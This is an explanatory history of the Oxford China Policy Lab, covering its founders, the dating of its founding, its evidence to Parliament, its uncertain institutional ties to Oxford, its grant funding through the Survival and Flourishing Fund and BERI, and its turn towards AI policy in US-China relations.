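# The Oxford China Policy Lab: its founding, founders and place at Oxford

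## Who founded the lab, and when

Scott Singer, a doctoral student, and Kayla Blomquist, a former US diplomat, co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) around 2022. It is a small research group in Oxford that studies the rivalry between the United States and China and the risks it creates for the rest of the world, above all in artificial intelligence. On its newsletter page, the lab calls itself "an interdisciplinary hub of China-focused research at Oxford" and says its policy research aims to reduce global risks from US-China "great power competition". In *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023), a notice of a grant to the lab, the Future of Life Institute described it as a non-partisan group of researchers.

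Great power competition is rivalry between the most powerful states for military, economic, technological and diplomatic advantage, with or without fighting. Much of the current competition between the United States and China involves tariffs, limits on technology exports, investment rules and the race to develop new technology. Researchers call other states affected by this rivalry "third countries". For example, a Dutch or British company can lose its Chinese customers because of an American export rule, and its government then has to decide whether to support the rule. In *Scott Singer*, a profile published by Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, Singer says the lab aims to reduce "structural risks" to third countries, which roughly means risks that come from the rivalry itself rather than from one bad decision or accident.

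Oxford's departments are part of the central university. They teach and supervise graduate students and run most organised research. The colleges are self-governing bodies with their own buildings, money and academic staff. They teach undergraduates in small groups and give graduate students a place to live, eat and meet people from other subjects. A doctoral student normally belongs to both a department and a college, so Singer was in the Department of Politics and International Relations (DPIR) and at Balliol College. A research group can be based in a college without belonging to any department, and an early university notice places OCPL at Balliol.

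### The two founders

Singer earned his undergraduate degree at the University of Chicago, where he studied economics and Fundamentals: Issues and Texts, a programme on classic texts. He then came to Oxford for an MPhil, a master's degree, in international relations, and stayed for a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. Before the lab, he worked for the US State Department, the US Senate and a biotechnology start-up, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Scott Singer*. He also held a Chinese-language fellowship in Taipei.

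His articles from 2020 to 2022 are a better guide to what he cared about when the lab began. He and Jasmine Chia wrote three articles and recorded a podcast on the Milk Tea Alliance, a loose online movement in which young democracy activists in Thailand, Hong Kong, Taiwan and later Myanmar supported one another. The first article, in November 2020, compared the movement with twentieth-century Black anticolonial thinkers. The second, that December, covered why it had succeeded and why it might fail, and the third, in July 2021, covered its influence in Myanmar. In September 2021 he and Rachel Bernstein wrote about American diplomacy in Taiwan, which the United States conducts through a nominally private organisation because it has no formal relations with Taiwan's government. That November he and Ben Silvian argued that universal basic income could help American strategy on China. In August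 2022 he published a guide for China watchers on when to ignore opinion polls on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart, Weibo.

Most of this is about third countries, so Singer was already writing about that part of the lab's later programme. Judging by the titles, he was not yet writing about artificial intelligence. The University of Oxford China Centre's undated profile, *Scott Singer*, calls him the lab's co-founder and director and gives his doctoral topic as the strategic reasons for targeting civilians through violence, economic sanctions or disinformation. His thesis was therefore not about artificial intelligence at that point, although he was already running the lab.

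Blomquist had more of a background in technology policy. She studied international relations, public policy and Mandarin at the University of Denver, and spent time at Peking University. She then served four years as a diplomat in the US Mission to China, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kayla Blomquist*. Her work there covered the governance of emerging technologies, human rights and the use of new technology in government services. She has also managed grants for democracy-building and anti-corruption projects in East and Southeast Asia.

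Kayla Blomquist held her diplomatic posting before she came to Oxford. She studied there at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the university department that studies the social effects of digital technology. Her OII profile, *Kayla Blomquist*, lists an MSc in the social science of the internet from September 2021 to August 2022 and a DPhil from September 2023. These dates are the most useful ones for establishing when events in the lab's early history took place.

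It seems reasonable to treat Singer and Blomquist as the lab's two founders, although their profiles do not name each other. The Oxford Internet Institute credits Blomquist as a co-founder, as does the Future of Life Institute's *Kayla Blomquist*. Three Oxford profiles credit Singer, as does the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Scott Singer*, written after he had joined that think tank. None of these pages mentions a third founder, and a university notice from the lab's first year or so names Singer and Blomquist as its two directors. A third person could in principle have helped found the lab and left before then.

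None of these accounts covers how the founders met, who had the idea or how they divided the work. The short description on the lab's newsletter page doesn't include the founders' names or the lab's origins.

### Dating the founding

The founders' profiles contain no founding date either. The newsletter page includes the note "Launched a year ago", but this refers to the newsletter rather than the lab, and it counts back from the day the page is viewed.

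The earliest dated record of the lab is of a small grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists the lab among the groups that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, intended to support in the second half of 2022. A mark beside the lab's entry shows that it had received a "speculation grant", an advance the fund gives some applicants before the full round ends.

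That mark helps date the application more closely, because only early applicants could get an advance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) set a general deadline of 30 August, but required anyone who wanted an advance to apply and request it by 23 August. The fund expected to decide on most of these requests by 7 September and to pay most of the advances by 11 October. If the fund kept to its rules, somebody had applied in the lab's name by 23 August 2022.

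This is an inference from the rules, since the application is not public, and it shows only that the lab had a name and a plan by then. People often apply for money for a group that hardly exists yet, and may form it only after the first grant. Someone who counts a lab as founded when it starts producing research might reasonably choose a date some months later.

The earliest possible founding date is harder to establish. Singer was publishing on his department's blog by November 2020, but Blomquist became a student at Oxford only in September 2021. If they started the lab as fellow students there, which is the natural reading of "co-founded" for a group based at Oxford, it began in the academic year 2021–22, possibly in the last months of 2021. "Around 2022" is therefore a fair date and "by August 2022" is slightly more informative, but "founded in 2022" is a little more exact than the documents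 support.

### The evidence to Parliament

The lab's earliest datable work was a joint submission to the Foreign Affairs Committee, a group of MPs who examine the government's foreign policy, a few months after the grant application. Singer and Blomquist wrote it for OCPL with Sam Hogg of *Beijing to Britain*, a newsletter on relations between Britain and China. Singer and Hogg had already written an article together, "Britain's Golden Era with China is Truly Dead", which the magazine *Foreign Policy* published on 23 September 2022. In the mid-2010s, British ministers used the phrase "golden era" for the close trading relationship they hoped to have with Beijing.

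The Foreign Affairs Committee was examining the Integrated Review, the government's March 2021 statement of its security, defence, development and foreign policy, which ministers were about to update. According to UK Parliament's *Update to the UK's Integrated Review*, the inquiry focused on how the new version should deal with China, but also covered the changes that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The inquiry was an unusually good opening for a new group with something to say about Britain and China. The committee's *Update to the Integrated Review evidence session and call for evidence* (2022) invited anyone to submit up to 3,000 words on a single question, what the government should change.

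Oxford's announcement of the submission is undated, but the inquiry's timetable narrows things down:

- On 11 November 2022 the committee issued its call, with a deadline of 28 November.
- Other people's submissions came out in the middle of December. King's College London's research database gives 12 December as the publication date of *Written evidence to 'Update to the UK's Integrated Review'* (2022), and Lancaster University's gives 14 December for *Written evidence on "Update to the UK's Integrated Review"* (2022), which was about sea power.
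- On 18 December the committee published its report.

Singer, Blomquist and Hogg most likely submitted their text in the second half of November, and the committee most likely published it in December. A later date is possible, because UK Parliament gives 31 May 2023 as the end date of the inquiry *Update to the UK's Integrated Review*, but a submission after the report would have served little purpose.

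The argument survives in summary. In *Evidence on 'boosting UK-China capabilities' published by UK Foreign Affairs Committee*, a notice from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, the three authors call China the "biggest systemic challenge facing the United Kingdom" and say that Britain lacks the expertise to make informed decisions about it. They ask for "a mature approach", by which they mean dealing directly with security concerns and holding to democratic values without inflaming the language. They make four recommendations:

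1. Britain should build up its Mandarin skills and its first-hand experience of China from the bottom up.
2. The government should become better at coordinating, and at devising and carrying out complicated policy towards China.
3. It should apply the policies it already has more thoroughly, using existing experts where it can and training new ones where there are gaps. The authors' examples are export controls, research integrity and investment security (the screening of foreign investment in sensitive businesses).
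4. It should set up a "China House" that works across departments and brings all of this together.

The name "China House" comes from the nickname of the US State Department's Office of China Coordination, which the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* later cited as a possible model for Britain. The American office sits within the foreign ministry, but Singer, Blomquist and Hogg wanted a British unit that worked across departments. This follows from their third recommendation, because in Britain the rules on exports, universities and investment do not all belong to the Foreign Office.

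All four recommendations are about the British state's knowledge and organisation. None is a call for a harder or softer line on China, and none mentions artificial intelligence. The underlying claim is that Britain already had many of the policies it needed but too few people who understood China well enough to carry them out. There is little here to persuade someone who thinks the real problem was a lack of political will, because a government can have plenty of Mandarin speakers and still put trade first. Timing is also a problem, because a minister can create a coordinating office in months, but training the people who would make it useful takes years. For some time, a China House would have had to share out the same few specialists.

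The committee itself put more weight on firmness. In *The more reliant we are on others, the less resilient we are* (2022), the Foreign Affairs Committee said it would support changing China's official label from "systemic competitor" to "threat", provided the new label came with carefully judged changes of policy and was not "empty rhetoric". That condition is close to the three authors' warning about language, but the view is common among people who work on China, so the similarity can't be taken as a sign of their influence.

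The department's notice calls the submission a paper "published as part of the UK Government's Update", and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of Singer refers to "official written evidence" for the Integrated Review. The notice's headline is more accurate, since it names the Foreign Affairs Committee as the publisher. The committee is part of Parliament, not the government, and it routinely publishes evidence it receives without endorsing it. The episode shows that by the winter of 2022–23 OCPL was a working group with two named directors, an outside partner and money for this project from a university scheme. The notice also describes the submission as part of the lab's "ongoing work".

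### Whether students led it

The lab was student-led in the summer of 2022. On 23 August, the deadline for the early grant requests, Singer was working on his doctorate and Blomquist was in the last month of her MSc.

Calling both founders students was no longer quite accurate by the time of the parliamentary evidence. The department's notice describes Singer as a DPhil candidate but Blomquist as "an MSc alum" of the Oxford Internet Institute, which fits the one-year gap between her two degrees in the institute's own dates. So from September 2022 to September 2023, a student and a recent graduate ran the lab together. Both were students again once Blomquist began her DPhil. The label is also a little misleading about their experience, because one had spent four years as a diplomat in China and the other had worked for the State Department and the Senate.

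## How far the lab is part of the University of Oxford

Two students can start a group at Oxford, find rooms for it and put "Oxford" in its name without the university taking any responsibility for what they do. The lab may have been more than that. The public descriptions of it fit three different arrangements:

- a research group inside the university;
- a circle of people who happen to study or work there;
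- an independent policy organisation that recruits at Oxford and raises its money elsewhere.

The difference affects who employs the staff, who is responsible for the research and who would keep the name if both founders left.

### The Balliol base and the OPEN money

The best evidence that the lab has a place inside the university is one sentence from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. In its notice about the parliamentary evidence, the department calls the lab a research group "based out of Balliol College's Balliol Interdisciplinary Institute", a body within the college. The sentence names a specific host, and the department published it about a group that one of its own doctoral students was running. The 2023 grant notice, the 2024 seminar listings and the lab's newsletter page don't mention Balliol.

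"Based out of" is a vague phrase, though. It could mean an office, a small grant or a line on a list of college projects, and the department doesn't explain which. Even a formal place at Balliol would make the lab a college project rather than part of a university department. The wording probably came from Singer or Blomquist, since university news pages tend to rely on what researchers send in. If so, it may still be true, but it is a description by insiders rather than a decision about the lab's status. It also dates from around the winter of 2022–23, so it doesn't show where the lab has been since.

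The department adds that the Oxford Policy Engagement Network (OPEN) paid for "this particular project", meaning the evidence to Parliament. According to the University of Oxford's *OPEN (Oxford Policy Engagement Network)*, the network brings together researchers, doctoral students and professional staff who want to share their expertise with policymakers. Members hear about parliamentary inquiries in their field, which is how somebody at the lab might have learned of the Foreign Affairs Committee's call. They can also get training, ask OPEN's staff for advice on a draft proposal, and apply for money. In 2026 the network's seed fund was taking applications for up to £1,000. The department doesn't say how much the lab's project received or which scheme the money came from.

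Money from OPEN almost certainly gave the lab no formal status. The University of Oxford's *Public Policy Challenge Fund* sets out the rules for a larger university scheme of this kind. A researcher applies through the university's internal award system with at least one partner from the policy world, and is expected to consult their department's research support staff first, so the applicant already belongs to a department. These rules are for a 2025 round, and the arrangements in 2022 may have been looser. If they were similar, the grant is evidence that somebody at the lab belonged to Oxford, which nobody doubts, but it is little evidence of the lab's own status.

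### People who happen to be at Oxford

Other descriptions are vaguer. On its newsletter page, the Oxford China Policy Lab places its research "at Oxford", which could mean the university or the city. The Future of Life Institute wrote of researchers "based at the University of Oxford", which would be true of any group whose members had places there. The law and security publication Lawfare comes closest to placing the lab itself inside the university, in a short biography that describes Singer as co-founder and director of the lab "at the University of Oxford". But contributors usually supply these biographies themselves, and the word "at" is weak evidence that the lab is part of the university.

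The lab's two seminars in 2024 show how a group like this can use the university without clearly belonging to it. Oxford Talks, the university's events calendar, lists the lab as the organiser of both:

- On 22 February, Sam Hogg, who had co-written the parliamentary evidence, gave a one-hour session called "UK-China Relations: The State of Play".
- On 20 May, Samuel Seitz of Oxford and Nicola Leveringhaus of King's College London spoke for an hour and a half on China's nuclear strategy, under the title "Where Are the Nukes and Where Are They Going?"

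Both events took place in seminar rooms in the Manor Road Building, which houses Singer's department. The department also advertised Hogg's talk on its events page (University of Oxford, *UK-China Relations*) as open to the public and followed by questions.

The contact details suggest a more distant relationship with the university. The calendar entry links to a commercial website outside the university's domain, and the contact address for questions about Hogg's talk was a Gmail account. An established university centre would normally use university addresses for both. This is fairly weak evidence, because academics often run projects on outside websites to avoid waiting for the university's IT staff. The rooms are also weak evidence of a closer relationship, since a doctoral student in the department could plausibly have arranged to use them. The listings fit a group whose members could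 use Oxford's facilities but which had no administrative home of its own there.

Tech Policy Press' *Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung* describes one of the lab's fellows, who was taking an MPhil in international relations at Oxford while also working for two other research groups. A fellow like Hung is tied to the university through the degree, and the lab is one of several affiliations.

An informal circle of friends can run a seminar series from a Gmail account, but someone has to hold the lab's several hundred thousand dollars, keep the accounts and sign the contracts.

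### Who has paid for the lab

Nearly all the lab's known money has come through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and sometimes for other donors. In each round, a panel of evaluators estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and the donors decide how much weight to give each evaluator. An algorithm then calculates grant amounts from these judgements, and the donors can adjust them. The fund designed the process to favour groups that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a large grant doesn't mean the whole panel was impressed.

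The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements contain five entries for the lab, across its 2022 list, its 2023 announcement, its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Round | Donor | Sum recommended | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $10,000 | An advance of $13,645 replaced it |
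| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $252,000 | None |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,000 | An advance of $13,645 replaced it |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $219,000 | Includes an advance of $10,000 |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $719,000 | Includes an advance of $100,000 and a matching pledge of $239,000 |

The first grant was larger than the $10,000 recommendation. Under the fund's rules, an advance that exceeds the final recommendation replaces it, so Tallinn meant to give $13,645. The same figure appears again a year later, but it seems more likely that the fund listed one payment twice than that it made two advances of exactly that size.

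The jump in 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn helped to found and that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute published its own notice of the $252,000 on 6 December 2023. The lab was one of only four groups listed in that round's table as receiving money from the institute. Tallinn himself recommended only $1,000 for the lab.

Only $480,000 of the $719,000 recommended in 2025 was unconditional. The other $239,000 was a matching pledge, which offered a dollar for every outside dollar that reached the lab by 30 September 2026. Counting the repeated advance once, the recommendations come to about $965,000 without the match and about $1.2 million with all of it. Tallinn accounts for roughly three quarters of the smaller total. The fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants.

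All five entries are for "general support", which a group can spend on salaries, travel or rent as it sees fit, while OPEN's money was for one piece of work and on a different scale. In the 2025 round, the lab's recommendation was more than twice the $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an established university programme in which both founders have been affiliates.

### Why a charity in Berkeley receives the grants

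In every round, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) receives the grant for the lab. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes BERI as an American public charity that Andrew Critch founded in 2017 to help university groups working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Tallinn is also one of BERI's main donors and had given it more than $7 million by July 2022. The lab needed a charity to receive its grants because the Survival and Flourishing Fund arranges grants to existing charities and sends projects without an institutional home to a sister scheme.

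The way the lab receives its grants from Tallinn gives some reason to think it stands outside the university. In the 2025 round, his grant for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative went to the University of Oxford Development Trust Fund, whereas the lab's grants did not go through Oxford's accounts.

But BERI mostly serves groups inside universities. In a call for new partners from about 2023, BERI invited "university-affiliated research groups and individual academics" to apply for help that is hard to get through normal university channels, such as buying software and food, paying for taxis and hiring experts. By then it had provided over $6 million of such support at Oxford, Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. A group fully part of Oxford might choose BERI simply because it is faster.

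The grant tables show BERI receiving money for both a university centre and a company, so its name beside a grant is little evidence of the lab's status. In 2022 it received $168,000 for its collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is part of the University of California, Berkeley. In 2023 it was the receiving charity for MATS London Ltd, a company. The Berkeley entry is for a "collaboration" between BERI and the centre, while the lab's entries, like the company's, are for the group itself. This makes the lab look slightly more like a separate organisation.

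BERI may have done more than pass on money. In a comment on *War between the US and China* (2022), an essay by Jordan Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad on the shortage of China expertise, somebody writing for the lab said it was drafting a research agenda on AI and US-China competition, a "project supported by BERI". The commenter hoped to hire a research assistant later. The comment is undated, but the essay appeared soon after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, so the link with BERI may be nearly as old as the lab. BERI hires people for its other partners. If it did the same for the lab, early staff could have worked on an Oxford project without being employed by Oxford or the lab.

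The tables don't show whether the lab has since become a separate company or charity. Other groups' entries have changed when they did this. Money for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative went through another organisation in 2024, then to Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited in 2025. The lab's entry still listed BERI in 2025. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already had a company in 2023 and still took its grants through a charity called Founders Pledge. An American donor can have tax reasons for giving this way, so the lab could have incorporated without its grant entries changing.

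The lab was operating like an organisation by about September 2025. In its newsletter *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*, Hogg signs as Head of Policy Engagement and writes that colleagues had briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders in several countries over the past year. A disclaimer separates the experts' opinions from "organisational views", as think tanks' disclaimers commonly do. The newsletter doesn't mention a department, a college or any other host.

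### The founders' own ties

Much of the impression that the lab belongs to Oxford comes from its founders' many connections there. Besides their degrees, both have been "DPhil affiliates" of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Singer also held a Clarendon Scholarship, one of the university's main awards for graduate students, and has a profile at the China Centre.

These ties are between people and the university. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profiles of Singer and Blomquist list their roles at the lab separately from their affiliations and degrees, and neither profile presents the lab as one of the initiative's projects. Personal ties are also temporary, since a doctoral student's place ends with the degree. Singer has already taken a post at the Carnegie Endowment.

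Blomquist's doctoral funding is particularly easy to confuse with the lab's. The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* lists her in the class of 2025. The programme covers five years of tuition and fees, and pays a stipend of $40,000 a year at British universities and a further $10,000 for research costs. The stipend alone would total $200,000 over five years, not far below the same institute's grant to the lab. This money supports a student, so it doesn't belong in the lab's total. The lab probably still benefits, since the programme's research priorities include how third countries can reduce the risks of US-China competition in AI, which is close to the lab's subject.

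### What would settle the question

Each of the three accounts may have been roughly right at a different time. If the lab was a college project, that would explain the Balliol description of 2022–23, but not why the college's name then disappears. If it was an informal circle, that would explain the borrowed rooms, the Gmail account and the student fellows, but this is hard to believe once the lab has a head of policy engagement and most of a million dollars. If it was an independent organisation, that would explain the money and the staff, provided the Balliol base was nominal or has lapsed. This last account best fits the lab since about 2024, though part of the evidence is only that no host is named.

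The most useful document would be the agreement under which BERI holds the lab's money. Under English law, an unincorporated group can't sign a contract in its own name, so someone else must have signed for the lab. If the university or Balliol signed, the lab has a host. If a company signed, the lab is an independent organisation. If only Singer and Blomquist signed, the lab was legally still just the two of them. An employment contract for any of the lab's staff would be nearly as useful. For the early period, Balliol's records should show whether its Interdisciplinary Institute gave the lab a room, a grant or only an address.

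## How the lab's mission, staff and activities changed

There is more evidence of what the lab's members have worked on than of who employs them. In late 2022 they told MPs that Britain needed more Mandarin speakers and a China House. By September 2025, nearly every item in their newsletter was about artificial intelligence. The lab may have started in general China policy and then moved to AI, or its founders may have had AI in mind from early on while also working on Britain's relations with China.

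### The mission statements

The lab and its founders have described its purpose in slightly different words. The newest description may be on a page that London Futurists, a podcast about new technology, made for an episode with Blomquist. The page has no date, but it links to a report from the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, so it is probably from late 2025 or 2026.

| Where | Date | Stated aim | Place of AI |
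|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's China Centre profile | Undated, probably about 2022 | Research the impact of US-China relations around the world | None |
| Singer's DPIR profile | Undated, after November 2022 | Reduce structural risks to third countries | Particular focus, with other emerging technologies |
| Future of Life Institute grant notice | 6 December 2023 | Reduce the possibility of global risk from great power competition | Particular focus, with other emerging technologies |
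| Singer's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile | Undated, after November 2022 | Reduce structural risks in the US-China relationship | Only "emerging technologies" |
| Oxford China Policy Lab newsletter page | In use in May 2026 | Reduce global risks from great power competition | None |
| London Futurists episode page | Probably late 2025 or 2026 | Navigate risks in the US-China relationship "and beyond" | Only "emerging technology" |

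Only the Future of Life Institute's notice has a firm date, so the rest of the order is inferred. Singer's China Centre profile very likely came before the one from his department, DPIR. His thesis in the China Centre profile is on why states target civilians. In the DPIR profile, it is on how emerging technology turns national security problems into individual ones, and how public opinion will affect the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. His later work is nearly all on AI, so the thesis on civilians must be the older one. He also mentions his evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee only in the DPIR profile. The file name of his China Centre photograph seems to include the date 25 June 2021, which fits an early profile, although the text could be much newer than the picture.

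It is less clear whether the DPIR profile came before the grant notice. The latest article it lists is from September 2022, which would suggest the profile dates from 2023, but academics often forget to update their publication lists.

In this order, AI first appears in the lab's stated mission some time between 2022 and December 2023. This is weak evidence of a move from China policy to AI, because the China Centre profile could leave out AI without the lab having ignored it in 2022. The newsletter page doesn't mention AI either, though the newsletter is mostly about it. If the lab's undated comment about a research agenda on AI appeared soon after the 2022 essay it responds to, AI was among the lab's plans within months of its first grant application.

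Some of the differences probably also come from writing for different readers. "Third countries" suits a politics department and "global risk" suits the Future of Life Institute, so the lab's work may have changed less than its wording.

### Two submissions to the same committee

Singer, Blomquist and Hogg wrote to the Foreign Affairs Committee twice, in late 2022 and in March 2025. Both times the committee had asked broad questions about British foreign policy, so the three could largely choose their subject. In 2022 they wrote about the state's lack of China expertise and didn't mention AI, but in 2025 they wrote almost entirely about AI.

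The second inquiry was about soft power. In *Soft Power*, Blomquist, Singer and Hogg (2026) use the political scientist Joseph Nye's definition of the term, which is getting what you want by attracting others rather than forcing or paying them. The text is dated 3 March 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment republished it on 13 January 2026. They answer five sets of questions, including why soft power is important and how the Foreign Office should work with the media. None of the questions mentions AI. Other contributors chose other subjects, and the British Academy (2025), the national body for the humanities and social sciences, wrote about universities and research.

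They argue that Britain already has a good deal of soft power in AI. In 2023 it set up the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, to study the risks of advanced AI. That year it persuaded the United States and China to attend the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and to sign a joint declaration. South Korea and France held later summits, and several countries set up similar institutes. AI companies agreed to write safety frameworks, which are plans for preventing the most extreme harms from their systems.

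Blomquist and colleagues propose three ways to measure this influence: how many countries copy British institutions, how many companies adopt British-led commitments, and how much researchers abroad cite and work with British ones. They want the Foreign Office to train some diplomats as AI specialists and set up regular meetings between British AI companies and foreign diplomats. They also suggest that Britain share simple safety-testing tools with poorer countries and help India with the next summit.

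The measures don't quite match the definition. When Japan or Canada sets up an institute like Britain's, it shows that their governments liked the idea, but Britain may not have got anything else it wanted from them. Bletchley is a better example, because Britain wanted China and the United States to attend and both did. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration with no binding obligations, so even this doesn't show how much influence Britain would have over a decision that either country cared about.

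The paper's proposed role for Britain also contains a tension. Britain would be a trusted mediator between Washington and Beijing while building partnerships with Asian democracies as an alternative to Chinese models of AI governance. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt the neutrality of a mediator that was campaigning against their approach. The paper's best counterargument is that Chinese leaders have often praised the Bletchley Declaration, even though Britain was openly promoting its own ideas there. That may be harder to repeat if Britain presents its approach as a rival to China's.

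Some of the 2022 argument survives in the later submission. Both call for the British government to train people in subjects it knows too little about, first China and later AI. Both also address what a country other than the two great powers can do about their rivalry, which is the "third countries" part of the lab's mission.

### The letter to The Economist and other work on AI

Blomquist and Hogg made much the same case to two other audiences later in 2025. In its September newsletter, the lab reports that Parliament had published their evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in which they argued that Britain's approach to AI gives it considerable soft power and leverage in science. This seems to be a separate submission from the one in March, since it went to a different committee and Singer wasn't an author. It was probably for an inquiry into science diplomacy.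 *Written Evidence Submitted by Professor Sir Peter Horby*, which appears to belong to that inquiry, also addresses whether Britain's scientific standing gives it soft power.

In a letter to The Economist, published in *A selection of correspondence*, Blomquist and Hogg (2025) respond to an article about how Britain could compete in AI. They concede Britain can't match American spending, which they put at $320 billion for that year, or the size of China's AI industry. They think Britain's advantage is in safety and security, which will become more valuable as AI systems grow more powerful and governments worry more about controlling them. They say Britain could then sell its expertise in auditing and evaluating AI, and act as an "essential mediator" between the two leading powers.

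In another letter on the same page, Michael Hutson, an associate fellow at Oxford, argued instead that Europe and Britain could lead in new kinds of computer chip and in smaller, more efficient AI models. The disagreement is partly about whether a country can have much say over a technology it doesn't make. Blomquist and Hogg's position depends on foreign companies continuing to cooperate with the AI Security Institute, which they expect because of its international credibility. They don't explain what Britain would do if a company stopped cooperating.

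A later paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) accommodates both positions. It argues for backing British companies with specialised strengths in chips and models, partly because they would give Britain something to offer the United States and China in return for their technology. It also counts the AI Security Institute, alongside industry, as a source of British influence. This case is more convincing than the letter's, because a company that other countries need gives Britain bargaining power even when nobody is interested in British advice.

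The September 2025 newsletter gives a fair picture of what the lab was doing at the time. Of the four items of news about its own people, all four were about AI:

- the evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee;
- the letter to The Economist;
- a panel in which Blomquist asked speakers from Anthropic, a start-up and a Hong Kong university whether language models would change diplomacy;
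- a Carnegie commentary in which Singer doubted that China could spread AI across 90% of its economy by 2030.

Three of the four items on the reading list were also about AI, and the fourth was a US government report on China's manufacturing innovation centres.

In May 2026 the newsletter's page had the note "Launched a year ago", so it started between mid-2024 and May 2025, depending on how the website rounds. In September 2025 Hogg promised a separate newsletter project about the lab's research for that autumn, so the newsletter had probably been more of a digest of news and reading until then.

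The lab has also joined other groups' discussions of AI. The British Foreign Policy Group's *Expert Roundtable* describes an undated meeting on Britain's place in AI that included the lab, the Alan Turing Institute, the think tank Demos and others. Blomquist took part in two Oxford events on AI, in October 2023 and November 2024. The second was on "Track II" diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts) between the United States and China. The university calendar, OxTalks, lists her under the Oxford Internet Institute for both, so they are better evidence of her interests than of the lab's programme.

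### What remained of the China work

Judging by their titles, neither of the lab's two seminars in 2024 was about AI. In early 2026, when Keir Starmer became the first British prime minister to visit China since 2018, Hogg discussed the trip on a podcast as a member of the lab. The Spectator's *Sam Hogg* says the conversation covered what the Labour government hoped to gain and what it was risking. The subject was ordinary British politics and diplomacy, much like the lab's work in 2022.

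The two subjects also overlapped at an event in 2023, two years before AI filled the lab's newsletter. In the soft power evidence, Blomquist and colleagues cite a House of Lords session that year in which Blomquist discussed the conflict between free speech and moderating AI output. Their reference is a page on the lab's website about a Westminster panel on UK-China relations.

Most likely, the founders planned to work on AI almost from the beginning, and it became the lab's main subject by 2025. The lab still works on China policy, since most of its AI work is about China, Britain's position between the US and China, or both. Its work on China that doesn't involve AI has shrunk, and Hogg seems to do much of what is left.

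Outside events would be enough to explain the change. The Bletchley summit made AI a subject of British diplomacy with China in 2023, and the lab was well placed to work on it because one of its directors was a former technology diplomat. Funding may also have contributed. The Future of Life Institute's notice of its $252,000 grant that December lists AI as a particular focus, but the founders may have already wanted this focus and looked for a funder who shared it.

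### The research itself

The lab calls itself a research group, but most of its better-documented work is advice and commentary. London Futurists link to one piece under the lab's name, "United Kingdom: Balancing Safety, Security, and Growth". The Oxford Internet Institute says Blomquist was lead researcher of the *Oxford China Briefing Book*, but doesn't present the book as the lab's.

The soft power evidence has a similar gap. Blomquist and colleagues write that "OCPL research indicates" that successful soft power in AI needs a consistent message backed by action, but they cite no research for this. Of their fourteen notes, two refer to articles from Carnegie and only one, for the Westminster panel, refers to the lab's own website. The lab may share its findings with officials in private, but the lack of citations makes the quality of its research hard for an outsider to judge.

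### The OCPL Fellowship

The fellowship is the lab's training programme. *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*, a listing on the Effective Altruism website, describes it as three months of part-time training and mentorship. Applicants had to be Oxford graduate students or researchers affiliated with Oxford, and the deadline for the 2026 cohort was 15 November 2025. Fellows study US-China relations together with AI and other emerging technologies. They also get opportunities to publish and access to a network of experts and former fellows.

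An AI system wrote the description, and the website includes a request to report inconsistencies, so the lab's call for applications would be a more reliable source for the terms. The deadline, at least, is consistent with the lab's September newsletter, in which Hogg wrote that fellowship applications would open in the autumn.

Hung, the master's student who was a fellow while working for other research groups, lists the fellowship on a CV as running from December 2024 to July 2025. That is about eight months, more than twice the length in the listing. The lab may have shortened the programme, Hung may have included time spent finishing the research after the formal part ended, or the listing may be wrong.

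Hung received a £1,000 research grant from the programme in December 2024 and attended roundtables on China's AI governance and technology at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. The grant would pay for some travel or data, but it was not a salary, and Hung held several other research posts during the same months. It is unclear whether the 2026 fellows received a grant, because the listing doesn't mention one.

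According to the CV, the work for the lab was academic and policy research on AI safety debates and on China's "AI capacity building", which usually means helping other countries to develop and use AI. Two of Hung's 2025 articles closely match these subjects. In April, Hung wrote about AI safety for Tech Policy Press, which named the fellowship in Hung's biography. In September, Hung and Moritz von Knebel wrote in *The Diplomat* about why China exports AI infrastructure but not semiconductors. Both articles probably resulted from the fellowship, although the CV doesn't link them to it.

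### Who runs the lab

Hogg was the first known outsider to take a senior post. He founded the newsletter *Beijing to Britain* and wrote the 2022 evidence as the lab's outside partner. OxTalks still listed him under the newsletter when he spoke at the lab's seminar in February 2024, but he had closed it by that June, according to The Wire China's *Sam Hogg on What to Expect from Britain on China* (2024). He was the lab's Head of Policy Engagement by 3 March 2025, the date of the soft power evidence. He therefore joined between the seminar and that date, most likely after the newsletter closed. He brought a large readership among officials, politicians and embassies, which is useful for a lab that spends much of its time advising governments.

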